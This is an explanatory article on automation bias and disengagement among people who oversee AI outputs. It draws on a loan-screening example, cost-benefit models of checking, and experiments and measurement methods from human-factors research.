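# Automation bias and disengagement from human oversight in explainable AI

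## What are automation bias and disengagement from oversight?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Disengagement from oversight occurs when a person whose job is to check a system's outputs stops checking them, or checks them only as a formality. The two are separate but often lead to the same mistake. Both are failures of the overseer, the person who can accept, correct or reject an AI system's outputs. Banks and hospitals rely on overseers to catch a system's errors, and the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Explainable AI research tries to make systems show reasons for their outputs, partly in the hope that this will help overseers do their job better.

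Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications. The system recommends refusing a self-employed applicant because it has mistaken her irregular deposits for a sign of unemployment. The screen shows the word "refuse" and a button to confirm. One loan officer opens the file and finds two years of tax returns with a healthy profit. The recommendation puzzles her, but she confirms it because the system has processed many thousands of loans and has probably picked up something she cannot see. Her colleague would have confirmed the same refusal without opening the file, because he has sixty more in his queue and cannot remember when the system last got one wrong.

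Automation bias and disengagement from oversight can both lead a loan officer to accept an AI system's recommendation to reject an applicant. An officer shows automation bias if she reads the file and finds good evidence against the recommendation, but lets the recommendation outweigh it. An officer is disengaged if he accepts the recommendation without weighing the evidence. He doesn't have to think highly of the system to do this. He may be bored, behind on his work, or sure that nobody will ask about his decisions. The two problems also need different remedies. Requiring staff to open every file would change the disengaged officer's behaviour, but wouldn't help the biased officer, who already reads them. Telling staff the system's error rate might make the biased officer more willing to overrule it, but wouldn't reduce the disengaged officer's workload.

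In both cases the overseer accepted a wrong output, which researchers call over-reliance. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, objected that the term suggests a cause, and that organisations then respond with training or new procedures that don't address other causes. This objection is much weaker if the term refers only to the outcome that an experimenter can count, whatever its cause.

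The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. The forensic science paper *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm err became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster who did worse. In one task, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. According to *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, people lose trust more slowly in a human who makes the same mistakes as a machine.

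Efforts to reduce over-reliance can cause under-reliance. If the bank discovers its mistake and sternly warns its officers, they may start to overrule sound recommendations. The bank wants calibrated reliance, in which officers accept the system's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones.

### The early work on supervising machines

Both problems are older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) contains early descriptions of them in chemical plants and other process industries, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators were left to monitor them.

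Bainbridge's account of disengagement starts from vigilance experiments, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone has to notice when the alarms stop working, and an operator who has seen them work for months will not be looking. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

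She reached something close to automation bias through a different argument. A computer can make a well-specified decision faster than a person and weigh more factors, so the operator cannot verify the decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. But the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, so it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it. The loan officer with the tax returns in front of her is in much the same position.

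Bainbridge also saw the opposite error. She knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. She also cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She argued that operators can properly supervise a computer only if it makes decisions using methods and criteria, and at a speed, that they can follow. This condition resembles an early specification for explainable AI. Without it, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to find the point of disagreement. She accepted that the method people can follow may not be the most efficient.

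The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See (2004) gave an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in a US Army report, *A Framework of Automation Use*, that operators often do both. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that misuse can lead either to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. The two loan officers differ in the same way, though Parasuraman and Riley classed both failures as misuse.

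Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias experimentally in a study published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported their results to the industry as a warning about cockpit design. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the same line of research, Skitka defined the two kinds of error that the field still uses. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it against other information or despite contradictory information.

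In that report's experiment, 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

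| Measure (average per student) | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' performance overall, but it also produced errors that rarely occurred without it. Only one student in the aided group resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23.1 per cent followed every one. Excessive trust in the aid does not easily explain this, because the students underrated it. When Skitka asked them how often it was right, their average estimate was about 81 or 82 per cent, and the true figure was 94. They still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. These were students earning course credit, so we can't use the results to estimate how often trained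 pilots err.

Commission and omission describe what the aid did. In an error of commission it gave bad advice, and in an error of omission it gave none. Neither term specifies what the person did, so commission can't be equated with automation bias, or omission with disengagement. Both loan officers committed an error of commission because they acted on a wrong recommendation. Skitka's definition includes both cases, one under "without checking" and the other under "in spite of".

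### One phenomenon or two?

A third term, automation complacency, comes from aviation. It means poor monitoring of an automated system, usually by someone who assumes nothing is wrong. Researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately for years. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two literatures together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap heavily and that attention is central to both.

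Researchers still disagree about how separate automation bias and complacency are, as Romeo and Conti (2025) describe in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two share mechanisms, while others, such as Wickens and colleagues, stress that they arise from different states of mind and different situations. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably for simplicity, but some of what they report favours keeping them apart. Lyell and Coiera found in an earlier review that automation bias occurs even in people who have only a single task, so competition between tasks cannot fully explain it. Romeo and Conti also grant that automation bias depends partly on how people decide, not only on where their attention goes.

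The two positions are partly compatible. Limited attention may contribute to both failures, but the failures may still respond to different remedies, which gives designers of oversight a practical reason to keep them separate. Disengagement is also broader than complacency, which involves believing that things are fine. A disengaged overseer may have no view, or may suspect trouble and approve the output anyway.

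In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) place attitudes toward algorithms on a spectrum from opposition, an extreme distrust, to loafing, an extreme form of complacency or bias. The ideal, which they call algorithmic vigilance, lies in the middle. The term loafing comes from social loafing, the habit of doing less when others share the work. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to describe people who follow a machine mindlessly because they are reluctant to think about its recommendations and explanations.

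The line usefully shows that pushing people away from loafing can push them too far, into opposition. Zerilli and colleagues even expected that curbing aversion to algorithms would matter more in the long run than curbing excessive enthusiasm for them. But the line has only one place for over-reliance, so both loan officers would be classed as loafing. That word fits the man who never opened the file but poorly describes the woman who read all of it, worked hard and gave in.

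### How the problem looks now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It treats the bias as a current risk of general-purpose AI, and specifically as a risk to human autonomy, because it discourages people from reasoning and verifying for themselves. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which over 30 countries and international organisations back through an advisory panel. Evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition of January 2025, though the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

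One experiment in that document, with 2,784 participants, is relevant to both failures. People labelled data using suggestions, some of them wrong, that they believed came from an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they held a more favourable view of AI. The extra effort could put off the officer with sixty files, while a high opinion of AI could sway his colleague. Counting only uncorrected errors cannot show how many came from each failure.

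Bengio and colleagues also extend the idea beyond decisions that are plainly right or wrong. In one study, when people wrote with a chatbot's help, both their texts and their own opinions shifted toward its suggestions. In another, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6 per cent three months after they began working with AI support, which echoes Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer practise. Overseers whose skills have faded are less able to check the machine's answers. Researchers have begun to apply the same concepts to AI systems that act as overseers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) asks whether language models that audit software for security flaws rely too heavily on assurances from the scanning programs they use.

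### What an explanation adds

The bank's system gave an opaque output, meaning an answer without usable information about how the system reached it. An explanation is any information presented with an output to show why the system gave it. Explanations come in several forms, and the loan case would look different with each.

- **Highlighted inputs** mark the parts of the data that counted most. The officer might see the irregular deposits picked out in colour on the bank statement. On a medical scan, the equivalent is a coloured patch over the suspicious region.
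- **Examples** show earlier cases that the system treats as similar, such as past applicants with patchy deposits who defaulted. A variant shows the smallest change that would have reversed the recommendation.
- **Written rationales** give the reason in ordinary language: "The applicant has no regular income."
- **Displayed reasoning** is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes out before its final answer. It can run to pages.

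Any of these explanations may be faithful or unfaithful. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. A written rationale can be fluent and sensible but have little to do with the calculation behind the recommendation, and an officer who checks such a rationale is not checking how the system reached its recommendation.

A confidence figure such as "87 per cent likely to default" shows the officer how sure the system is, but gives her no reasoning that she could check against the tax returns. It can still be useful, for instance in helping her decide how much time to spend on each file. Zerilli and colleagues count confidence and performance figures as a form of transparency. They suggest that these figures, along with a flexible division of tasks between person and machine, may keep people more vigilant than explanations do.

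Designers hope that people who see a system's reasons can spot the bad ones. According to slides on a NASA site, the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the worse people cope when it fails. The slides present transparency as a possible "free lunch" that would soften the failures without giving up the benefits.

An explanation might help in the bank. If the screen gives "no regular income" as the reason for refusing a loan, the officer who has just read two years of tax returns can see that the reason is false, and she no longer has to wonder whether the refusal is based on something she missed. Her colleague might benefit too, since checking one line takes far less time than checking a whole file. But he would have to open the file to learn that the line is wrong, and he may not do so because "no regular income" sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan.

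## Why does an opaque output lead people to defer or to stop checking?

An overseer who approves outputs without reading them may be lazy, but he may also have judged, correctly, that checking isn't worth his time. A simple model sets out that judgement. Checking an output pays when

p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance, as the overseer perceives it, that the output is wrong, and h is the chance that a check will reveal an error if there is one. L is the loss avoided by catching the error, and c is the verification cost, meaning the time and effort the check takes. L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes or pounds.

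The left side is a product, so one small factor can make checking pointless. A loan officer may believe that the system is often wrong and that a wrong refusal does serious harm. He still has no reason to open a file if he couldn't tell a wrong refusal from a right one after reading it.

Opacity lowers h and raises c. If the screen shows only the word "refuse", the officer doesn't know which documents in the file are relevant to the refusal, so he has to assess the application from scratch. If he then reaches a different answer, he can't tell whether he or the system made a mistake. If the screen also showed "no regular income", he could go straight to the tax returns.

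*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models verification as taking more effort the deeper it goes. Early checks catch obvious errors, while later ones require the worker to redo the calculation, consult outside sources or ask an expert. When an output is opaque, often only the later checks are possible. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, suggests that the effort of checking may limit the use of these systems more than the frequency of their errors does. A tool that copies fields out of documents is worth having even if someone reviews every output, because confirming a field is much quicker than finding it. In work that depends on judgement, checking an output can take nearly as much effort as making the decision without the tool.

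Opacity also makes it hard to estimate p for a particular case. Refusals given without reasons look alike, so the officer can rely only on his general impression of the system's record. Unless something else about a case stands out, the rule leads him to check every file or none.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from a study. L is 100 throughout.

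| Situation | p | h | c | p × h × L | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque output | 0.10 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Explanation, p unchanged | 0.10 | 0.6 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Explanation, p falls | 0.04 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.4 | No |

With the explanation, checking takes less effort and is more likely to succeed. If the officer's view of the system stays the same, he has more reason to check. But a sensible-looking reason may also make the system seem more competent, and if he now puts the chance of an error at 4 per cent, he stops checking.

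The explanation hasn't changed how often the system errs. Suppose the true rate is 10 per cent, so 100 files contain ten errors. An officer who checks the opaque outputs spends 400 and misses five errors, which cost 500, for a total of 900. With the explanation and an unchanged p, he spends 300 and misses four errors, for a total of 700. With the explanation and the lower p, he checks nothing and misses all ten errors, for a total of 1,000. The bank is then worse off than with no explanation, even though the explanation made checking easier. A fall in p would do no harm if it happened only when the output was right, but that would require explanations of wrong outputs to look less convincing than explanations of right ones.

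Giving up can be reasonable for the officer but bad for the bank, because he weighs only the part of L that he feels. If he feels half of it, checking an opaque output brings him 2.5 and costs him 4. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to programmers who review code changes written by AI agents. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a cost-benefit account with maze puzzles and found that people do weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

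A more accurate system weakens the case for checking because it lowers p and may also lower h, since human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). Over time h can fall further as overseers' skills fade, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes to the work of overseeing itself. Opacity seems to make complacency worse. According to the research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to become complacent with highly reliable systems, particularly when nothing explains the systems' behaviour.

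### Longer checks and better pay

An overseer also chooses how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The search is worth starting only if the error rate is above κ divided by the net harm of missing an error. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it does harm equivalent to 600 minutes, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent.

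Above that threshold, an overseer who knows the true error rate checks less as the system improves, and the share of outputs released with an error stays at 0.85 per cent. A better system makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. But making errors easier to find lowers the threshold, so fewer errors get through. This is a good argument for explanations that shorten the search.

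Misjudging the error rate wastes time, and underestimating it wastes more than overestimating it. With the same figures and an error rate well above the threshold, an overseer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Someone who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. Few overseers can know the true rate, since showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system is below the threshold would require checking 352 outputs and finding no errors.

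Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures each against company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures than when he gave it the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none.

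Knowing the AI's exact error rate wouldn't remove the problem. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who either accepts an AI's answer or solves the task alone. Solving it takes effort, so a rational person accepts the AI's answer even when it is somewhat less accurate than their own would be. The largest accuracy gap they will tolerate equals the burden of that effort divided by the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and the effort is as unwelcome as losing 0.2 points. Someone who would be right 85 per cent of the time then does slightly better by accepting answers from an AI that is right 76 per cent of the time.

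An employer could pay for independent effort. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's suggestions on the screen. Participants whose pay depended only on correct answers accepted the AI's label without trying the task on about 50 per cent of images. A bonus for solving any image correctly themselves cut this to 13 per cent, and a bonus only for images on which the AI was unsure cut it to 20 per cent.

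Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3 per cent without a bonus, 63.2 with the general bonus and 65.3 with the targeted one. Both bonuses also made people less willing to accept the AI's label on images where it outperformed humans. With the general bonus, participants often chose to "solve" an image but then entered the AI's answer, so they only appeared to check it.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when people are paid only for accuracy, the cost of keeping their effort above zero grows without limit as the AI's accuracy rises. A worker who copies a very accurate system already earns almost the full reward.

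### What the model leaves out

The model describes a decision about whether to check, so it fits the officer with sixty files in his queue better than his colleague, who had already read the tax returns when she gave in. At least four other causes help explain why people defer.

One reason is anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to the first answer a person sees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which participants anchored on an algorithm's risk score. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in them widened. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, a position paper by Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke that reports no experiment of its own, suggests how this can happen. When people start from the system's output, they reason backwards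 to see whether it makes sense, instead of working from the evidence to a conclusion. Holmberg and colleagues argue that this can turn a decision-maker into a passive supervisor.

People may also treat the machine as an authority. In interviews for *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), clinicians discussed a proposed AI system that would check the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Some worried that junior colleagues wouldn't feel confident enough to overrule it, though the interviews don't show how often this would happen. A machine can also lose its authority when it makes mistakes. The sharp drop in trust may come from the expectation that machines will be flawless, which *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* calls a "perfect automation" schema.

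An opaque output also gives the overseer no stated reasoning to dispute. *Holding AI to Account* (2022) describes radiologists who used a system that marked suspicious areas on mammograms without saying why. When they disagreed with a mark, they had to come up with their own explanation of why it should be ignored. The loan officer who read the tax returns was in the same position, because the output was only "refuse", with no reason given that she could rebut.

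Finally, people feel less responsible for a task they share with colleagues. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, suggests that this diffusion of responsibility also occurs when people share a task with an automated system. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians may hand responsibility to the machine in this way when they accept its guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. This effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

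A model explains very little if it can fit any behaviour, and one could fit most of these causes into this model after the fact. Authority would lower p, a lack of grounds would lower h, and shared responsibility would lower the L that a person feels. A better test is to raise the stakes and see whether deference falls, as it should if people are weighing the benefits and drawbacks of deferring.

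### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran such a test as part of five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from a language model. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that its answers were almost always wrong, which meant following them couldn't count as sensible delegation.

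In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In the others, they saw answers recorded in advance, which appeared on request in experiments 1b to 3 and automatically in experiment 4. In some conditions, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
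|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2 per cent. Some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, which averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

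Financial incentives changed behaviour in the direction that the cost-benefit model predicts. When advice was optional, participants asked for it less often, for example on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. Accuracy among people with AI rose from 7–11 per cent to 14–17 per cent. With money at stake, accuracy without AI was 27–33 per cent, so incentives closed only part of the gap. They also barely restored participants' use of "I don't know" as an answer.

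The results without stakes are weak evidence of poor judgement, because wrong answers carried no penalty and even a doubtful suggestion was worth entering. The results with stakes are stronger evidence, because answering made sense only for participants who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Participants with AI did think so. Their average confidence in experiment 2 was 73.5, although they got only 17 per cent of the questions right. In experiment 3, the average results and the payment rule imply that participants lost about 36 cents each over six questions with AI, and about 3 cents without it. Participants with AI had a reason to be careful, but they greatly underestimated their chance of being wrong.

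The experiments can't fully separate automation bias from disengagement. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked anything up, and they leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an existing answer, or responded to its fluency. The ten-cent stake was also small. The experiments show that people defer to brief, unexplained answers, but none compared advice with and without reasons, so they can't show how much of that deference is due to the missing explanation.

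In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether a chatbot gave right or wrong advice in three experiments with 1,372 people, who could choose to consult it while solving reasoning problems. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Using the chatbot raised people's confidence even after errors. Rewards and feedback didn't remove the pattern, and people who trusted AI more deferred more. Deferring can therefore be a good policy overall and still leave people unable to notice when it fails.

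### Do people check less when the system is better?

If people check a system more when they perceive errors, they should check a better system less. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, formalizes this argument and tests it on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees a machine's signal about a candidate and can either rely on it or find out the truth at a cost C. Investigating is worthwhile only when the signal leaves the chance that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, the recruiter investigates candidates with a 20 to 80 per cent chance of being good and relies on the machine for the rest.

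A more precise machine puts fewer candidates in the range where the recruiter investigates. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless machine, because they investigate everyone, or with a perfect one, because there are no mistakes to catch. In between, the recruiter trusts some signals that are wrong, so a more precise machine can lead to worse decisions.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and decide which candidates to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked with no AI or with a tool that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or almost all of the time, and they knew from their instructions which they had. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 résumés were practice with feedback, and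 the main analysis covers the other 32.

The table adds the estimated effect of each tool to the average for recruiters without one.

| AI tool | Seconds per résumé | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Almost perfect | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent tool spent much less time on each résumé than those with the 75 per cent tool, and followed its advice more often. But there is little sign that the better tool made them work less than they would have alone, because they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference was 1.4 seconds, well within the margin of error. The weaker tool made people slow down. The groups didn't differ reliably in how many sections of each résumé they opened, so recruiters with the weaker tool probably spent the extra ten seconds thinking or rereading.

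The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point advantage of recruiters with the 75 per cent tool could easily be chance (p-value 0.52). Dell'Acqua's main claim, that people made better decisions with the worse AI, rests on a second preregistered measure, a ten-point score that accounts for recruiters' confidence. The difference on that score is borderline, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06.

Popular accounts have been less cautious. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, but the study found that they did slightly better on average.

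In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) objects to the economist's lesson that firms might want a worse AI. He points out that the better tool was right 85 per cent of the time on its own, while recruiters who used it were right about 74 per cent of the time because they overruled it. He thinks the recruiters deferred to the tool too little, and that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

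The objection holds for this task. The main failure with the better tool was under-reliance, and even recruiters who knew that their tool was almost perfect overruled it often enough that they were right only about 85 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, and he acknowledges that this excludes cases in which the machine is more accurate than the person. His experiment was such a case, because recruiters working alone were right less often than the weaker tool. Their h in the checking model was therefore low, and more effort could help only to a limited extent.

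The objection doesn't apply to every kind of oversight. The tools and the résumés were based on the same survey data, so the recruiters had little information that the tools lacked. The loan officer, however, has tax returns that explain the deposits the system misread. A firm also needs to know how accurate its tool is before it can safely remove the people who check it. The experiment had correct answers to measure accuracy against, but workplaces often don't.

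Collins also questions what caused the differences between the groups. The instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters may have reacted to these words rather than the accuracy figures, which makes it hard to attribute the results to the quality of the AI itself. This is less of a problem for the idea that perceived error drives checking, since both the words and the figures would have changed how often recruiters expected the tool to be wrong. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy wouldn't replicate, but he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

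## How can the two failures be measured separately?

In experiments on over-reliance, researchers usually include some outputs they know to be wrong and measure the share of these that participants accept. They can't use that share to tell automation bias from disengagement. Both loan officers confirmed the wrong refusal, so each scores 100 per cent on that file, although only one had read it.

Splitting the share into two factors shows the difference:

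over-reliance = 1 − (checking rate × catch rate)

Disengagement lowers the checking rate, which is the share of outputs that an overseer examines. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer detects among those examined, because the overseer looks at the evidence and still sides with the system.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking rate | 50% | 30% |
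| Catch rate | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30% | 27% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 73% |
| Over-reliance if officers checked everything | 40% | 10% |
| Over-reliance if every check succeeded | 50% | 70% |

Suppose Group A worked without explanations and Group B with them. Group B's officers made far fewer checks, but each check was far more likely to succeed. A researcher who counted only accepted errors would miss this and report that explanations made almost no difference. Requiring officers to open every file would help Group B much more than Group A, as long as the extra checks were as careful as the voluntary ones.

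The formula assumes that officers accept whatever they don't check. An officer who distrusts the system and rejects its outputs unread will avoid some errors without detecting any. The formula also assumes that officers check right and wrong outputs at the same rate. If wrong refusals tend to look odd, Group B might check 30 per cent of all outputs but 60 per cent of the wrong ones, and its over-reliance would be 46 per cent. In that case the researcher needs the checking rate for wrong outputs alone.

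A low catch rate doesn't prove automation bias either, because the errors may be hard to see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the reasons people miss a warning sign. It helps to have a comparison group of officers who never see the system's recommendation. If they spot the healthy profit in 90 per cent of files, and officers who see "refuse" act on the profit in only 60 per cent of the files they read, the recommendation probably accounts for the gap.

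### Ability to spot errors and readiness to object

An officer who objected to every refusal would have a perfect catch rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, accounts for this by also counting objections to correct outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker proposed applying this theory to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024).

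In this model, each output gives the overseer an impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The overseer objects when the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. If H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags and F is the share of right outputs that they flag, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

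Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(16%) is about −1. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and a d′ of zero means the overseer does no better than chance. The criterion, c, rises as the overseer becomes less ready to object. The following invented example shows one officer before and after a change to the screen.

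| | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| After | 31% | 7% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The officer is as good as before at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, but now needs stronger evidence before objecting. Over-reliance has risen from 50 to 69 per cent, and under-reliance has fallen from 16 to 7 per cent.

Overall accuracy can hide this shift or even rise because of it. If 10 outputs in 100 are wrong, the officer's correct decisions rise from about 81 to 87, because most of the outputs the officer accepts are right. If 50 in 100 are wrong, correct decisions fall from about 67 to 62. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised its combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the analysis found no sign that they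 affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. The higher score is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people spot errors.

The best criterion, c, depends on how often the system errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an officer has a d′ of 1 and the system is wrong one time in ten. If missing an error does nine times as much harm as a needless objection, the best c is 0, and the officer should flag 69 per cent of wrong outputs and 31 per cent of right ones. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the best c is about 2.2, and the officer should hardly ever object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection to score how well job candidates check AI work, and treats over-reliance as accepting that work too readily for the stakes. This treatment comes close to a measurable definition of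 automation bias, since it specifies how much weight the output deserves.

Disengagement can distort these measures. If the officer in the "before" row keeps the same skill and criterion but opens only half the files, she flags 25 per cent of all wrong outputs and 8 per cent of all right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.73 and a c of 1.04. She appears to have become reluctant to object, although she treats the files she reads as she did before. Researchers can avoid this distortion by calculating both measures only for outputs that the overseer examined.

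Measuring the two failures separately also requires a fair number of wrong outputs. Skitka's flight simulation contained six wrong instructions per student, so a single response changed a student's rate by 17 percentage points. Z is infinite for rates of 0 and 100 per cent, so someone who catches every error cannot be scored without a statistical correction.

What the criterion measures also depends on what a study counts as a hit. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) includes an AI that offers no recommendation, and it counts a theme correctly spotted in a word puzzle as a hit. Its criterion therefore doesn't measure readiness to object to an AI.

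### Whether the advice changed the decision

Some accepted errors are ones that the overseer would have made alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, exclude these by having people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. They leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because the final answer can't show which of the two the person relied on. That leaves two ratios:

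- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance would both be 100 per cent for someone with perfectly calibrated reliance. Suppose a system is wrong on 30 of 100 loans. An officer's first answer is right on 20 of those 30, and she keeps it on 12 of the 20, so her relative self-reliance is 60 per cent. On the other 70 loans, her first answer is wrong on 30, and she switches to the system's answer on 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 50 per cent.

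The same officer could have an over-reliance score of 60, 40 or 16 per cent, depending on how it is calculated. If she never changes an answer that the system agrees with, she accepts 18 of the 30 wrong outputs, or 60 per cent. She abandons a right answer on 8 of the 20 loans where she started with one, or 40 per cent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) divides those 8 by all 50 loans on which she and the system initially disagreed, which gives 16 per cent. Figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

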